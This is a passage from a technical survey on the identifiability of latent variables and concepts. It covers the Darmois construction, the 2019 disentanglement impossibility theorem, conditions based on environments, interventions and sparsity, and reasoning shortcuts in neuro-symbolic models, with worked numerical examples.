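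Non-Gaussianity, which makes the sources identifiable in the linear case, doesn't help here. Since u₁ and u₂ are uniform, we can transform each one separately to have any continuous distribution. So even if we knew the exact distribution of each true source, we could give the false sources the same distributions.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and that these solutions differ in nontrivial ways, unlike in the linear case. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) credits them with two general ways of producing false solutions. One is the Darmois construction, and the other uses measure-preserving transformations, which change the values of the latent variables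 without changing their joint distribution.

Rotation is a measure-preserving transformation of Gaussian sources, but other distributions also have such transformations. For example, two independent uniform sources fill a square evenly. A swirl within a disk inside the square can rotate points near the centre by a large angle and points farther out by smaller angles, falling to 0 at the disk's edge. The swirl preserves areas, so the points still fill the square evenly and the new coordinates are still independent and uniform. The map can be smooth, and it leaves everything outside the disk in place, but inside the disk the new coordinates are mixtures of the old ones.

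### The 2019 impossibility theorem

Around 2017, machine learning researchers began publishing many methods for learning "disentangled" representations from images alone. The word has no agreed definition, but the usual idea is that changing one true factor, such as the position of an object, should change only one learned variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning such representations this way is impossible without further assumptions.

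The theorem applies when there are at least two latent variables and their joint density is the product of their individual densities, which means that they are continuous and independent. If z is the vector of these variables, there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere.

The proof constructs such maps in five steps:

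1. Replace each latent variable with its rank as a fraction, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the normal distribution function to each one, which makes it standard normal.
3. Multiply the vector of variables by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Apply the normal distribution function to each result, which makes it uniform again.
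5. Apply the inverse of step 1, which restores the original distributions.

Only step 3 mixes the variables, and at that point they are Gaussian, so they stay independent. For two variables, any rotation mixes them unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. For more variables, Locatello and colleagues use a reflection that depends on a number between 0 and 0.5, and each choice gives a different map.

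If the true variables are uniform, steps 1 and 5 change nothing. The true values (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0) on the normal scale. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives the learned values (0.82, 0.82). If only the second true variable changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, both learned variables change, to (0.50, 0.97).

This defeats every method that uses only images. Suppose a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of z. Because f is invertible, a second model with latent variables f(z) can produce the same images if its mixing function first applies the inverse of f. Since f also preserves the distribution of z, the second model satisfies the same assumptions, and the method returns the same representation. But if the true factors are f(z), each learned variable depends on all of them.

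This problem is similar to the one in the country where people call the digit 4 "eight", but much more serious. A few annotations can't fix it as they do there, because no assignment of names to the learned variables is correct.

The theorem adds little mathematically to what was known. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as a slight variation on Darmois, and Locatello and colleagues themselves say that readers familiar with independent component analysis may not find it surprising. They consider the complete entanglement its main novelty. Their construction guarantees that every variable depends on every other, whereas whether a Darmois solution resembles the true sources depends on the data.

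### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about arbitrary generative models. It guarantees that the false latent variables have the right distribution, but not that the new mixing function is one we would have allowed. If we know something about how latent variables produce images, we may be able to rule out the new function.

In linear independent component analysis, uniform sources satisfy both premises, so the entangling maps exist. But f is nonlinear for these sources, and undoing it before applying the mixing matrix gives a nonlinear mixing function. Knowing that the true mixing is linear therefore rules out this false solution. For Gaussian sources, f is a rotation, so the new mixing function is another matrix and the false solution remains possible. This is why *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* defines identifiability relative to a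 class of mixing functions and a class of source distributions, and examines which restricted classes are identifiable.

Locatello and colleagues similarly write that disentanglement may be possible in practice if real data have a structure that a method can exploit, and that the assumptions have to hold for both the model and the data. Assumptions about the model alone are not enough. For example, a program that always applied the Darmois construction to the pixels in a fixed order would give the same answer each time, given enough data. The program's design would make that answer unique, but there would be no reason to expect it to match the true factors.

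The constructions also treat each observation as a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Data with more structure, such as video, can rule out many of the false solutions.

### Twelve thousand models

The theorem does not rule out methods whose built-in biases happen to suit the data, so Locatello and colleagues tested whether the leading methods of the time had such biases. All six were versions of the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers, ten in this study, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. Training also penalizes departures of these numbers from a simple target distribution, usually independent standard normal variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that this Gaussian target brings back the rotation problem in addition to the nonlinear one. The six methods strengthened or modified the penalty in different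 ways to encourage independence.

The researchers trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. The images showed simple shapes, cars and toys with known true factors, so the researchers could score every model with six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The other 41 percent came from the random seed, which determines details such as the network's starting weights. A run with a bad penalty strength often scored higher than a run with a good one because it had a better seed.

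The researchers found no reliable way to recognize the runs that happened to score well without access to the true factors. Quantities computed from images alone, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. The researchers also took the method and penalty strength that had scored best in one setting and used them in others. With the same dataset and measure but a new seed, the chosen model did at least as well as a randomly selected one in 80.7 percent of trials. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent, close to chance, when the measure was also different.

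The penalties did not even reliably produce uncorrelated variables. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every variable, and training uses random samples from the distribution they define. Stronger penalties generally made these samples less correlated. But people normally use the means as the learned representation, and stronger penalties generally made the means more correlated for all but one of the methods examined.

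These results show that the inductive biases of those six methods were not enough to find the true factors reliably, even on simple images. They don't confirm the theorem, because training can also end in a poor solution for reasons unrelated to identifiability. The networks were small and date from the late 2010s, and the results don't extend to later methods that use additional information.

### Discrete concepts and noisy observations

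The theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not apply to digits and yes-or-no attributes, because they don't have densities. In the discrete case, independence can sometimes rule out more of the alternatives. Suppose there are two independent yes-or-no concepts, and every image shows clearly which of the four combinations it belongs to, but not what the combinations mean. If both concepts are fair coin flips, all four combinations are equally common, and any of the 24 ways to code them as two yes-or-no variables makes those variables independent. If G₁ is 1 with probability 0.6 and G₂ is 1 with probability 0.7, the combinations have probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, and only 8 codings give independent variables. These 8 match the original concepts up to swapping them and relabeling their values. For example, a variable that records whether the two concepts differ can't be paired with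 G₁, because it is 1 with probability 0.7 when G₁ is 0 and with probability 0.3 when G₁ is 1.

This depends on every image revealing its combination. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with a single two-valued concept where noise prevents this. The example uses abstract states but can be read as a medical test. Suppose 1,200 people take a test, 600 test positive and 600 test negative, and nobody knows who is infected.

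In the imperfect-test model, 900 of the 1,200 people are infected. The test detects two thirds of infections and gives no false positives, so 600 infected people test positive, while the other 300 infected people and all 300 healthy people test negative. In the perfect-test model, 600 people are infected and all of them test positive, while the 600 healthy people all test negative. Both models therefore predict 600 positive and 600 negative results.

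After a negative result, the probability of infection is one half in the imperfect-test model and zero in the perfect-test model. Squires and Ravikumar define a model's concept extractor as this kind of inference from observation to concept. The two extractors differ even after relabelling, because the perfect-test extractor gives a certain answer after either result, while the imperfect-test extractor does so only after a positive one.

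Infinitely many models lie between and beyond these two. If a fraction p of the people are infected, with p at least one half, a test that detects a fraction 1/(2p) of infections produces the same results. When p is 1, everyone is infected and the test is a coin toss. Squires and Ravikumar describe the choice as a trade-off between explaining randomness by variation in the concept itself and explaining it by unreliable measurement.

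With invertible mixing, each false solution is at least a reversible recoding of the true variables taken together, but that is not true here. Randomly reclassifying a third of the infected people as healthy turns the states of the imperfect-test model into those of the perfect-test model, but no rule, deterministic or random, does the reverse.

Testing more people once each would not distinguish the models, but testing the same people twice would if the test's errors are independent. This is because nobody gets two different results in the perfect-test model, while a third of people do in the imperfect-test model.

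## What extra assumptions and data make latent variables identifiable

If the mixing function φ is invertible, every false solution replaces the latent variables z with h(z) and φ with φ ∘ h⁻¹, for some invertible map h. Suitable assumptions can rule out such a solution, and so can further data that it doesn't fit.

### Counting the maps that remain

The new mixing function φ ∘ h⁻¹ must belong to the class of functions we allow, and the new latent variables h(z) must have a distribution we allow. Xi and Bloem-Reddy define the set of maps h that meet each condition and prove that the ambiguity left in the model is exactly the intersection of the two sets. Assuming linear mixing shrinks the first set, and assuming non-Gaussian sources shrinks the second.

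Squires and Ravikumar use this argument to derive the classical theorem on linear independent component analysis, adding one assumption at a time. For two sources, the steps are:

| Assumption added | Maps that remain |
|---|---|
| The mixing function is invertible | All invertible maps |
| It is also linear | All invertible 2 × 2 matrices |
| The sources are independent with variance 1 | Rotations and reflections |
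| At most one source is Gaussian | Eight matrices that only reorder the sources or change their signs |

Adding an assumption can only remove maps from this list. Independence rules out little without linearity, because some nonlinear maps mix the latent variables yet keep them independent. If we assume only linearity, every invertible matrix is still allowed.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy's result covers observations with added noise, provided that the noise has a fixed distribution and doesn't make different models indistinguishable. Squires and Ravikumar extend it to other kinds of random mixing, but require every candidate model to have two stages. First, an invertible function turns the concepts into an intermediate quantity. Then a random step, the same in all candidate models, turns this quantity into the observation. For example, if a concept has ten values and each produces a Gaussian cloud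 of measurements, the intermediate quantity is the cloud's mean and covariance. The two medical tests in their earlier example don't meet this requirement, because no shared random step that keeps different distributions distinct can produce both the perfect test and the unreliable one.

A small intersection guarantees a unique answer, but the answer is correct only if the true process satisfies the assumptions. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider triangular mixing functions, in which the first observed variable depends only on the first latent variable, the second on the first two, and so on, and each observed variable increases with the last latent variable it depends on. Once we also fix the latent distribution, only the identity map remains. But triangular functions are flexible enough to fit almost any continuous data. For height and weight, such a model would return recoded versions of the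 percentiles from the Darmois construction, even if these are unrelated to the true causes.

### A second environment removes the rotation

The example of two loudspeakers with Gaussian signals shows how additional data can replace an assumption. The microphones again record x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂. In the first session, both sources have variance 1. Before the second session, someone turns up the second loudspeaker, which raises its variance to 4, but the microphones stay in place. Datasets like these, which come from different conditions but share a mixing function, are called environments. We know which session each recording belongs to, but not the variances or the mixing matrix A.

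In the first session, the recordings have variances of 5 and 2 and a covariance of 3. In the second, the variances are 8 and 5 and the covariance is 6. We start by whitening the first session, for instance with

w₁ = (2x₁ − 3x₂)/√2 and w₂ = x₂/√2,

which are uncorrelated there and have variance 1. If W is the matrix of this transformation, then R = WA takes the sources to the whitened variables. Since AAᵀ is the covariance matrix of the first session,

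RRᵀ = W(AAᵀ)Wᵀ = I,

so R is a rotation or reflection. The first session contains no information about which one.

Now apply the same W to the second session. The covariance matrix of w₁ and w₂ there is

R diag(1, 4) Rᵀ, which has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and −1.5 in the other two.

The whitened variables have a correlation of −0.6 in the second session, so they can't be the independent sources. The formula also shows how to find the sources, because it says that the columns of R are the eigenvectors of this matrix, with eigenvalues 1 and 4. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Projecting onto them gives

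(w₁ + w₂)/√2 = x₁ − x₂ = z₁ and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 = x₁ − 2x₂ = −z₂.

We have recovered both sources, one with the wrong sign. The eigenvectors have no natural order or sign, so we are left with the same eight matrices as for non-Gaussian sources.

This fails if somebody turns up both loudspeakers equally. The second covariance matrix is then R diag(4, 4) Rᵀ = 4I for every rotation R, so the second session doesn't help us determine R. With three sources whose variances grow by factors of 1, 4 and 4, we can separate the first source from the others, but any rotation of the second and third still fits the data.

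### Auxiliary variables

Nonlinear mixing leaves more maps to exclude, so we usually need more environments. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues assume that every observation comes with an auxiliary variable, such as a time, a place or a session number. They also assume that the latent variables are independent given this variable, and that their distributions change with it while the mixing function stays the same.

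The shared mixing function lets us compare densities. When a function turns z into x, the density of x is the density of z times a factor for how much the function stretches space at that point. This factor is the same in all environments, so it cancels when we divide the density in one environment by the density in another. If the latent variables are Gaussian with changing means and variances, the comparison of environment e with a baseline environment 0 is

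log pₑ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ (aₑᵢ zᵢ² + bₑᵢ zᵢ) + cₑ.

We can estimate the left side from the observations without knowing z. For n latent variables, the right side contains 2n unknown quantities, the zᵢ and their squares. Enough different comparisons determine these up to a linear map. For a similar setting, *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) states the variability condition that the matrix of the coefficients aₑᵢ and bₑᵢ must have rank 2n. This requires at least 2n + 1 environments including the baseline, so at least 21 for ten latent variables.

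In the Gaussian case, the linear map can't mix the latent variables. A learned variable z₁′ must be a weighted sum of the true zᵢ and zᵢ², plus a constant. Its square must also be such a sum, because the learned model has the same form as the true one. If z₁′ contained z₁², its square would contain z₁⁴, and if it contained both z₁ and z₂, its square would contain z₁z₂. The sum can't include either term, so z₁′ is a single true variable, rescaled and shifted.

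The number of environments matters less than how they differ. If two Gaussian sources have mean 0 and equal variances within each of a thousand environments, the coefficients of z₁² and z₂² are equal in every comparison, so the data still can't rule out a rotation of the sources. A latent variable whose distribution never changes drops out of the comparisons. For example, if the auxiliary variable is the hospital where a scan was taken, and patients' ages have the same distribution in every hospital, the comparisons contain no term for age.

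### Interventions on latent causes

Independence given an auxiliary variable is implausible when one latent variable causes another. For example, outdoor temperature V₁ affects room temperature V₂ in every building and season. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) uses experiments to separate such variables. An intervention changes how one latent variable is generated and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. A perfect intervention also removes the influence of that variable's causes, as when an experimenter sets the room temperature at random regardless of the weather.

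Two latent variables are provably identifiable up to permutation and element-wise invertible maps from three datasets: one without interventions and one with a perfect intervention on each variable. It can be unknown which intervention affected which variable. The proof compares the density of the data with and without an intervention. An intervention on V₁ changes its density from p₁ to p̃₁ but not the way V₂ depends on it, so the ratio of the two joint densities is p̃₁(v₁)/p₁(v₁), a function of V₁ alone. If the learned model attributes the same intervention to its variable Z₁, the ratio must also be a function of Z₁ alone. Provided the ratio has a nonzero slope everywhere, V₁ can then depend only on Z₁. The learned model's other variable, Z₂, could still mix V₁ and V₂, but the perfect intervention on V₂ rules this out by making V₂ independent of V₁.

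The learned model might also attribute the two interventions to the wrong variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude this with a genericity condition, which requires that the original and changed distributions are not fine-tuned to each other. For more than two variables, their theorem needs two different perfect interventions on each variable, and the learner must know which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable. The learner could know this if, for example, somebody repeated an experiment with a different setting of the same instrument. The two distributions in a pair must differ everywhere. If they agree in some region for more than one variable, a map such as the swirl in a disk can mix those variables there.

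Imperfect interventions are generally not enough. Suppose the room temperature is V₂ = V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is the heater's contribution, and the experimenter changes only how much U₂ varies. A learner can then return U₂ instead of V₂ as the second concept, alongside V₁. This solution fits perfectly because V₁ and U₂ are independent in every dataset and the intervention affects only U₂. But U₂ is the temperature difference V₂ − V₁, not the room temperature. If the experimenter instead sets V₂ at random, V₂ − V₁ depends on V₁, so the false solution no longer fits.

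*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the latent variables are Gaussian and affect each other linearly. It then needs only one perfect intervention per variable, for any number of variables, and gets the stricter guarantee of identification up to permutation and scaling. The paper's counterexamples show that these conditions can't be weakened much. Fewer interventions than variables are not enough, even for linear mixing, and interventions that fix a variable at one exact value are not enough for nonlinear mixing. If the interventions are imperfect but change more than the noise, one can recover which variables are upstream of which others, but not the variables themselves. If every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph fits the data.

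In one of their experiments, the latent variables were the coordinates of balls in computer-drawn images. The researchers measured success with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between learned and true variables under the best one-to-one matching. Their method scored 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten, while an ordinary variational autoencoder scored between 0.19 and 0.31. The researchers simulated an intervention on every coordinate, which would be hard to do for the concepts in a collection of photographs.

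### Sparse dependence

If each measurement depends on only a few latent variables, mixing those variables usually adds dependencies. Suppose three microphones record x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ and x₃ = z₁ + z₂, where the sources z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. This description has four nonzero weights. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives a description with five, and most other angles give six. The description with the fewest nonzero weights is therefore the true one up to order and sign, even though the sources are Gaussian and there is only one environment.

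A learner that selects the sparsest description can select a false one, as it would in the original two-microphone room. Both microphones pick up both loudspeakers, so the true description has four nonzero weights. The false description, with sources rotated by 45 degrees, has only three, because in it the second microphone picks up a single source.

Sparsity can also mean that few concepts are active in each observation. Squires and Ravikumar derive a classical result from dictionary learning, which represents each observation as a combination of a few entries from a larger dictionary. In the simplest case, three concepts underlie only two measurements, and exactly one concept is nonzero at a time. The observations lie on three lines through the origin, which are visible in a scatter plot. Each line corresponds to a concept, and only the order of the concepts and the scale along each line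 are unknown.

More generally, if up to s concepts can be nonzero at once, the theorem requires any 2s columns of the mixing matrix to be linearly independent, which takes at least 2s measurements. Every combination of s concepts must also occur. If two concepts only ever appear together, their contributions fill a plane, and nothing distinguishes the two true directions from any other pair of directions in it. (Sparse autoencoders, which search for such directions inside trained networks, generally use a looser model that does not have this guarantee.)

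### Differences between classes

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proves its theorem from images with class labels, such as "shark" and "turtle". The learner models how the images in each class are distributed, rather than just predicting the label. Its main condition, called Structural Diversity, concerns which classes affect which concepts. The paper gives an example with four classes:

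| Concept | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | yes | no | no | yes |
| z₂ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| z₃ | yes | no | yes | no |

For each concept, some class must have it, and one or more classes that lack it must together have all the other concepts. Class A has z₁, while class C lacks only z₁. Class A lacks only z₂, and class D lacks only z₃. The theorem also requires the concepts to be independent given the class, and the learned table to have no more connections than the true one.

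The condition can hold even if the table isn't sparse. With ten classes and ten concepts, for example, it holds if each class lacks a different concept, which leaves 90 of the 100 connections in place. Concepts that don't depend on the class, such as the lighting, can be recovered only as a block unless we add assumptions about how they affect the pixels.

In the paper's example of failure, if all dog breeds have the same features, such as barking and being furry, comparing breeds doesn't separate those features. When some classes differ, comparing them can still separate some concepts. Suppose sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from all the shark concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle concepts, but not from each other.

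The evidence from real images is weaker than the theorem. The researchers varied one learned concept at a time and named it after the visible change, such as "sleeve length" for pullovers. These pictures are suggestive, but without the concepts' true values, they can't show that each learned variable corresponds to only one concept. The proof also takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, although actual class labels are zeros and ones.

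### Recovering only the concepts of interest

If an image has a thousand latent variables and we care about five, identifying all thousand is wasteful, so Rajendran and colleagues aim to recover only a chosen set of concepts. They treat each concept as a direction a in some latent space, so its value for a latent vector z is the weighted sum ⟨a, z⟩. The learner has a base dataset and several filtered ones, such as a collection skewed toward images with a certain intensity of red.

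They model the filter as a noisy selection around a value b. If the base density is p(z), the density after filtering is proportional to

p(z) exp(−(b − ⟨a, z⟩)²/2σ²).

Dividing by the base density removes p(z), whatever its form, and leaves only the chosen concept, so the other latent variables don't increase the number of datasets needed. For n concepts, n + 1 filtered datasets plus the base dataset are typically enough. Five concepts take seven datasets, compared with roughly a thousand for methods that recover every latent variable.

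The theorem guarantees that each chosen concept can be recovered up to order, scale and a shift, though the latent space as a whole remains undetermined. It does not guarantee that two concepts can be separated if they always appear in the same filters, for example if every collection that selects for red also selects for darkness, and vice versa. In simulations with two to four concepts of interest among three to eight latent variables, the MCC was between 0.86 and 0.98. These simulations satisfied the premise that concepts are linear directions, but for real images that is an assumption.

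### When the assumptions are only roughly true

In the two-session example, suppose the sources have a correlation of 0.1 in the second session, which slightly violates independence. With variances of 1 and 4, the eigenvectors turn by about 4 degrees. Each learned source then has a correlation of 0.998 with the right true source and 0.07 with the wrong one, measured in the first session. But if the second loudspeaker's variance rises only from 1 to 1.2, the same violation turns the eigenvectors by 24 degrees, and the correlations become 0.91 and 0.40. Both cases satisfy the variability condition, since the variances differ, but the second is much more sensitive to small violations of independence.

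*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of identifiability that allows for errors. Two learned representations f and f′ are nearly equivalent if some allowed map h brings them within ε of each other on practically every input. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact definition.

They also distinguish statistical identifiability, which is agreement between training runs, from structural identifiability, which is agreement with the process that generated the data. The Darmois construction with a fixed order of pixels achieves only statistical identifiability. So even if a network learns the same concepts from every random seed, that alone doesn't justify naming them after human ones.

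Their main theorem concerns a network with an encoder, which produces the representation, and a decoder, which turns it into an output that training determines uniquely. If the decoder preserved all distances exactly, the representation would be unique up to rotations, reflections and shifts. If it can locally stretch or shrink distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the representation is still unique up to these maps with an error of at most

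ε = c√(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The square root makes this bound demanding. For a distortion of 10 percent, it equals 0.46, and for 1 percent it is still 0.14, both multiplied by cΔ. Linear independent component analysis can then remove the rotation, leaving order and sign. This changes the error to Kε + K′ε² for constants K and K′, so a small error stays small if these constants are moderate.

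Nelson and colleagues need perfect reconstruction and a similar assumption about the true process to conclude that the representation matches the true latent variables. Under this assumption, equal-sized changes in the latent variables change the data by nearly equal amounts. An object's position in a photograph violates the assumption when the object moves behind a wall, because further movement no longer changes the image.

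An assumption can also be entirely wrong, not just slightly off. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated 50 processes with two latent variables and fitted some models with the right causal graph and intervention targets and others with wrong ones. Only the correctly specified models reached an MCC close to 1. They also usually fitted held-out data best, so comparing the fit of several models can often reveal a wrong structure if the correct model is among them.

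### Finite data, imperfect training and checks

Nearly all these theorems assume that we know the distribution of the observations exactly and have found a model that fits it perfectly. With 100 independent recordings, the estimated correlation between two unrelated Gaussian sources is typically off by about 0.1. That error is as large as the violation that turned the eigenvectors by 24 degrees, so a small sample can distort the result as much as a false assumption can.

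Training can also fail when the data are sufficient. Buchholz and colleagues tested their method on a problem with five latent variables, linear mixing and 50,000 samples. With a linear encoder it reached an MCC of 0.90, but with a more flexible neural network it reached only 0.05. They attribute such failures to the optimizer, which often misses the best solution when the interventions change the variances but not the means. Their theorem covers this case and implies that the best solution is essentially unique, but it doesn't show how to find it.

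Some conditions can be checked from data. In the two-session example, the eigenvalues show whether the variances changed by different factors. Whether the sources are independent is harder to check, because any two invertible covariance matrices allow a solution that is uncorrelated in both sessions. If the recovered sources are clearly correlated in a third session, at least one assumption is false. For class differences, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proves that the table of classes and concepts can be recovered up to the order of the concepts without assuming Structural Diversity. One can therefore learn the table and then check whether it meets that condition, though the theorem's other assumptions still have to hold.

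Other conditions depend on knowledge from outside the dataset. An experimenter who sets a room's temperature at random knows that the intervention overrides the weather, but someone who finds the recordings later may not. Nelson and colleagues describe their bound on the decoder's distortion as difficult to test. They also discuss a theorem on contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize altered versions of the same input. The theorem's guarantee depends on how the alterations change the true latent variables, and checking this would require access to those variables.

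## When class labels are the only supervision

Most concept-based models learn from labels for the final task, such as the sum of two digits or the decision to stop a car, rather than from several environments or interventions. How much these labels reveal about the concepts depends on the rule that connects the two, whether that rule is fixed or learned, and which combinations of concepts occur in training.

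### Right labels from wrong concepts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept extractor that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels (the probability the model gives to the correct labels), even though its concepts differ from the true ones. Such a model is already at an optimum, so neither longer training nor more examples of the same kind will correct it.

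Their example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the extractor turns on its "red light" variable in both cases and never turns on "pedestrian". Every decision is still correct. But if engineers reuse these concepts in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

With only these two yes-or-no concepts, we can count the concept maps that the rule permits. An empty road with no red light must map to itself, because no other combination leads to "go". Each of the other three combinations leads to "stop" and can map to any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 maps. Of these, 21 merge at least two combinations. The remaining six lose no information, but only two meet the condition for matching: the identity and the map that exchanges the two concepts. One of the other four maps copies "pedestrian" correctly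 but marks "red light" as present when exactly one of the two is actually present.

Marconato and colleagues prove that this way of counting works in general. They consider every deterministic concept map α, meaning one that sends each combination of true concepts to a single combination of learned ones. With the rule β\* fixed, a map is permitted if

β\*(α(g)) = β\*(g)

for every combination g in the training data. The proof assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. The identity is always permitted, and every other permitted map is a reasoning shortcut. The count depends on the rule, the combinations that occur in training, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor.

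### Sums

Suppose that all 100 pairs of digits occur in training and that one extractor reads each image separately. We can then write α(a) for the symbol it outputs for the digit a. If the inference layer is a fixed adder, a perfect fit requires α(a) + α(b) = a + b for all digits a and b. For two images of the same digit, this becomes

α(a) + α(a) = 2a,

so α(a) = a. The only permitted map is the identity. The labels determine even the names of the symbols, because the adder treats each symbol as a number.

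Separate extractors, α₁ for the left image and α₂ for the right, give the same result. The condition α₁(a) + α₂(b) = a + b is equivalent to α₁(a) − a = b − α₂(b). The left side depends only on a and the right side only on b, so both must equal a constant. A nonzero constant would move 0 or 9 outside the range of the ten symbols.

A network that reads both images together is far less constrained, because it can return any pair of symbols with the right sum. Ten pairs add up to 9, for example, and each can map to any of the ten. Multiplying the possibilities over all sums gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ permitted maps, including the one that swaps the two digits. Reading the images separately therefore matters as much as the adder does.

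Suppose the inference layer is an empty table that the model fills in during training. The symbols no longer have numerical values, so the argument with 2a fails. But two digits still can't share a symbol. If 4 and 7 did, the pairs (4, 5) and (7, 5) would use the same table entry, which would have to be both 9 and 12. The possible concept maps are therefore the 10! one-to-one relabellings of the digits, and each one determines the whole table. Matching can recover the names in every case.

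### Parity

With parity labels and a fixed rule, α(a) + α(b) must be odd exactly when a + b is odd. This holds if and only if α preserves the parity of every digit or changes the parity of every digit. If α changed the parity of only some digits, pairing one of those with one of the rest would give a wrong label.

Two of the digits 0 to 3 are even and two are odd. A map that preserves parity has two choices for each of the four digits, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such maps, and another 16 flip the parity of every digit. Of these 32 permitted maps, 8 are one-to-one and 24 merge digits. For instance, the extractor can output 0 for both even digits and 1 for both odd ones.

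With ten digits, each digit has five choices, so there are 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps. Only 2 × (5!)² = 28,800 of them are one-to-one.

A learned table allows still more maps, because it requires only that no symbol stands for both an even and an odd digit. The table below gives the counts for one extractor that reads the images separately, with all pairs present in training.

| Task | Inference layer | Permitted maps | One-to-one | Merging |
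|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, ten digits | fixed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, ten digits | learned | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 | 0 |
| Parity, four digits | fixed | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| Parity, four digits | learned | 84 | 24 | 60 |
| Parity, ten digits | fixed | 19,531,250 | 28,800 | 19,502,450 |
| Parity, ten digits | learned | 833,763,690 | 3,628,800 | 830,134,890 |

These counts don't give the probability that training finds each map. About one in 680 of the permitted maps for ten digits and a fixed parity rule is one-to-one, but training does not select a map uniformly at random. Some maps are easier to learn than others, and the outcome also depends on the network's starting weights, its architecture and how similar the images are. A perfectly fitted model must have the right concepts if only one map is permitted, but it could have the wrong ones if there are more.

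The counts also leave out extractors that assign probabilities to several symbols. Marconato and colleagues show that for models that reason with probabilities, any mixture of permitted maps also fits the labels perfectly, so two permitted maps imply infinitely many optimal solutions. For an image of a 0, for example, an extractor can assign probability one half to each of the symbols 0 and 2, since both are even. However, some architectures cannot represent every mixture. An equal mixture of the identity and a map that changes every parity fits the labels only if the two images' parities change together. An extractor that reads the images independently would change exactly one parity half the time, which would produce the wrong label.

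### When some digit pairs are missing

The result for sums used every pair of digits, or at least every pair of equal ones. With fewer pairs, merging becomes possible even with a fixed adder. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse a task called MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 but only the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 4). The sums of the first two pairs determine the symbols for 0 and 1. The other two pairs require

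α(2) + α(3) = 5 and α(2) + α(4) = 6.

These equations have three solutions within the range 0 to 4:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended map | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First alternative | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second alternative | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The first alternative uses symbol 3 for both 2 and 4, and the second uses symbol 1 for both 1 and 3. A model with the first alternative gets every training sum right, but it predicts 6 when given two images of a 2.

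We can see which pairs would prevent this by drawing each digit as a point and each training pair as a line joining its digits. If α(2) is too high, α(3) and α(4) must be too low by the same amount, and the error keeps changing sign from one point to the next. A loop with an odd number of lines forces the error to be 0, because going around it would make the error at the starting point equal its own negative. Adding the pair (3, 4) to MNIST-Half creates a triangle and leaves only the intended map. Adding (2, 2) has the same effect, since it creates a loop with one line. A training set can therefore determine every symbol without any pairs of equal digits, provided it contains enough pairs of different digits.

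When the inference layer is learned, missing pairs also leave parts of the table undetermined. Bortolotti and colleagues consider a version of the parity task whose training data contain all pairs except those with an even digit on the left and an odd one on the right. A model can fit these data by reducing each even digit to 0 and each odd digit to 1, then subtracting the right symbol from the left. This gives the correct labels for the training pairs: 0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1. For the missing pairs, it gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a valid label.

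Learning the correct concepts would not solve this problem. Even if the extractor recognizes all ten digits perfectly, 25 of the table's 100 entries are for pairs that never occur in training. Each of those 25 can be 0 or 1, so 2²⁵, or about 34 million, different tables fit the data.

### Intended semantics

A definition of success for models that learn both parts has to allow relabelled concepts but reject a table that doesn't fit them. Bortolotti and colleagues call their version intended semantics. It requires a permutation P of the concepts and an invertible map ψ that recodes each concept separately, such that

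α = ψ ∘ P and β = β\* ∘ P⁻¹ ∘ ψ⁻¹.

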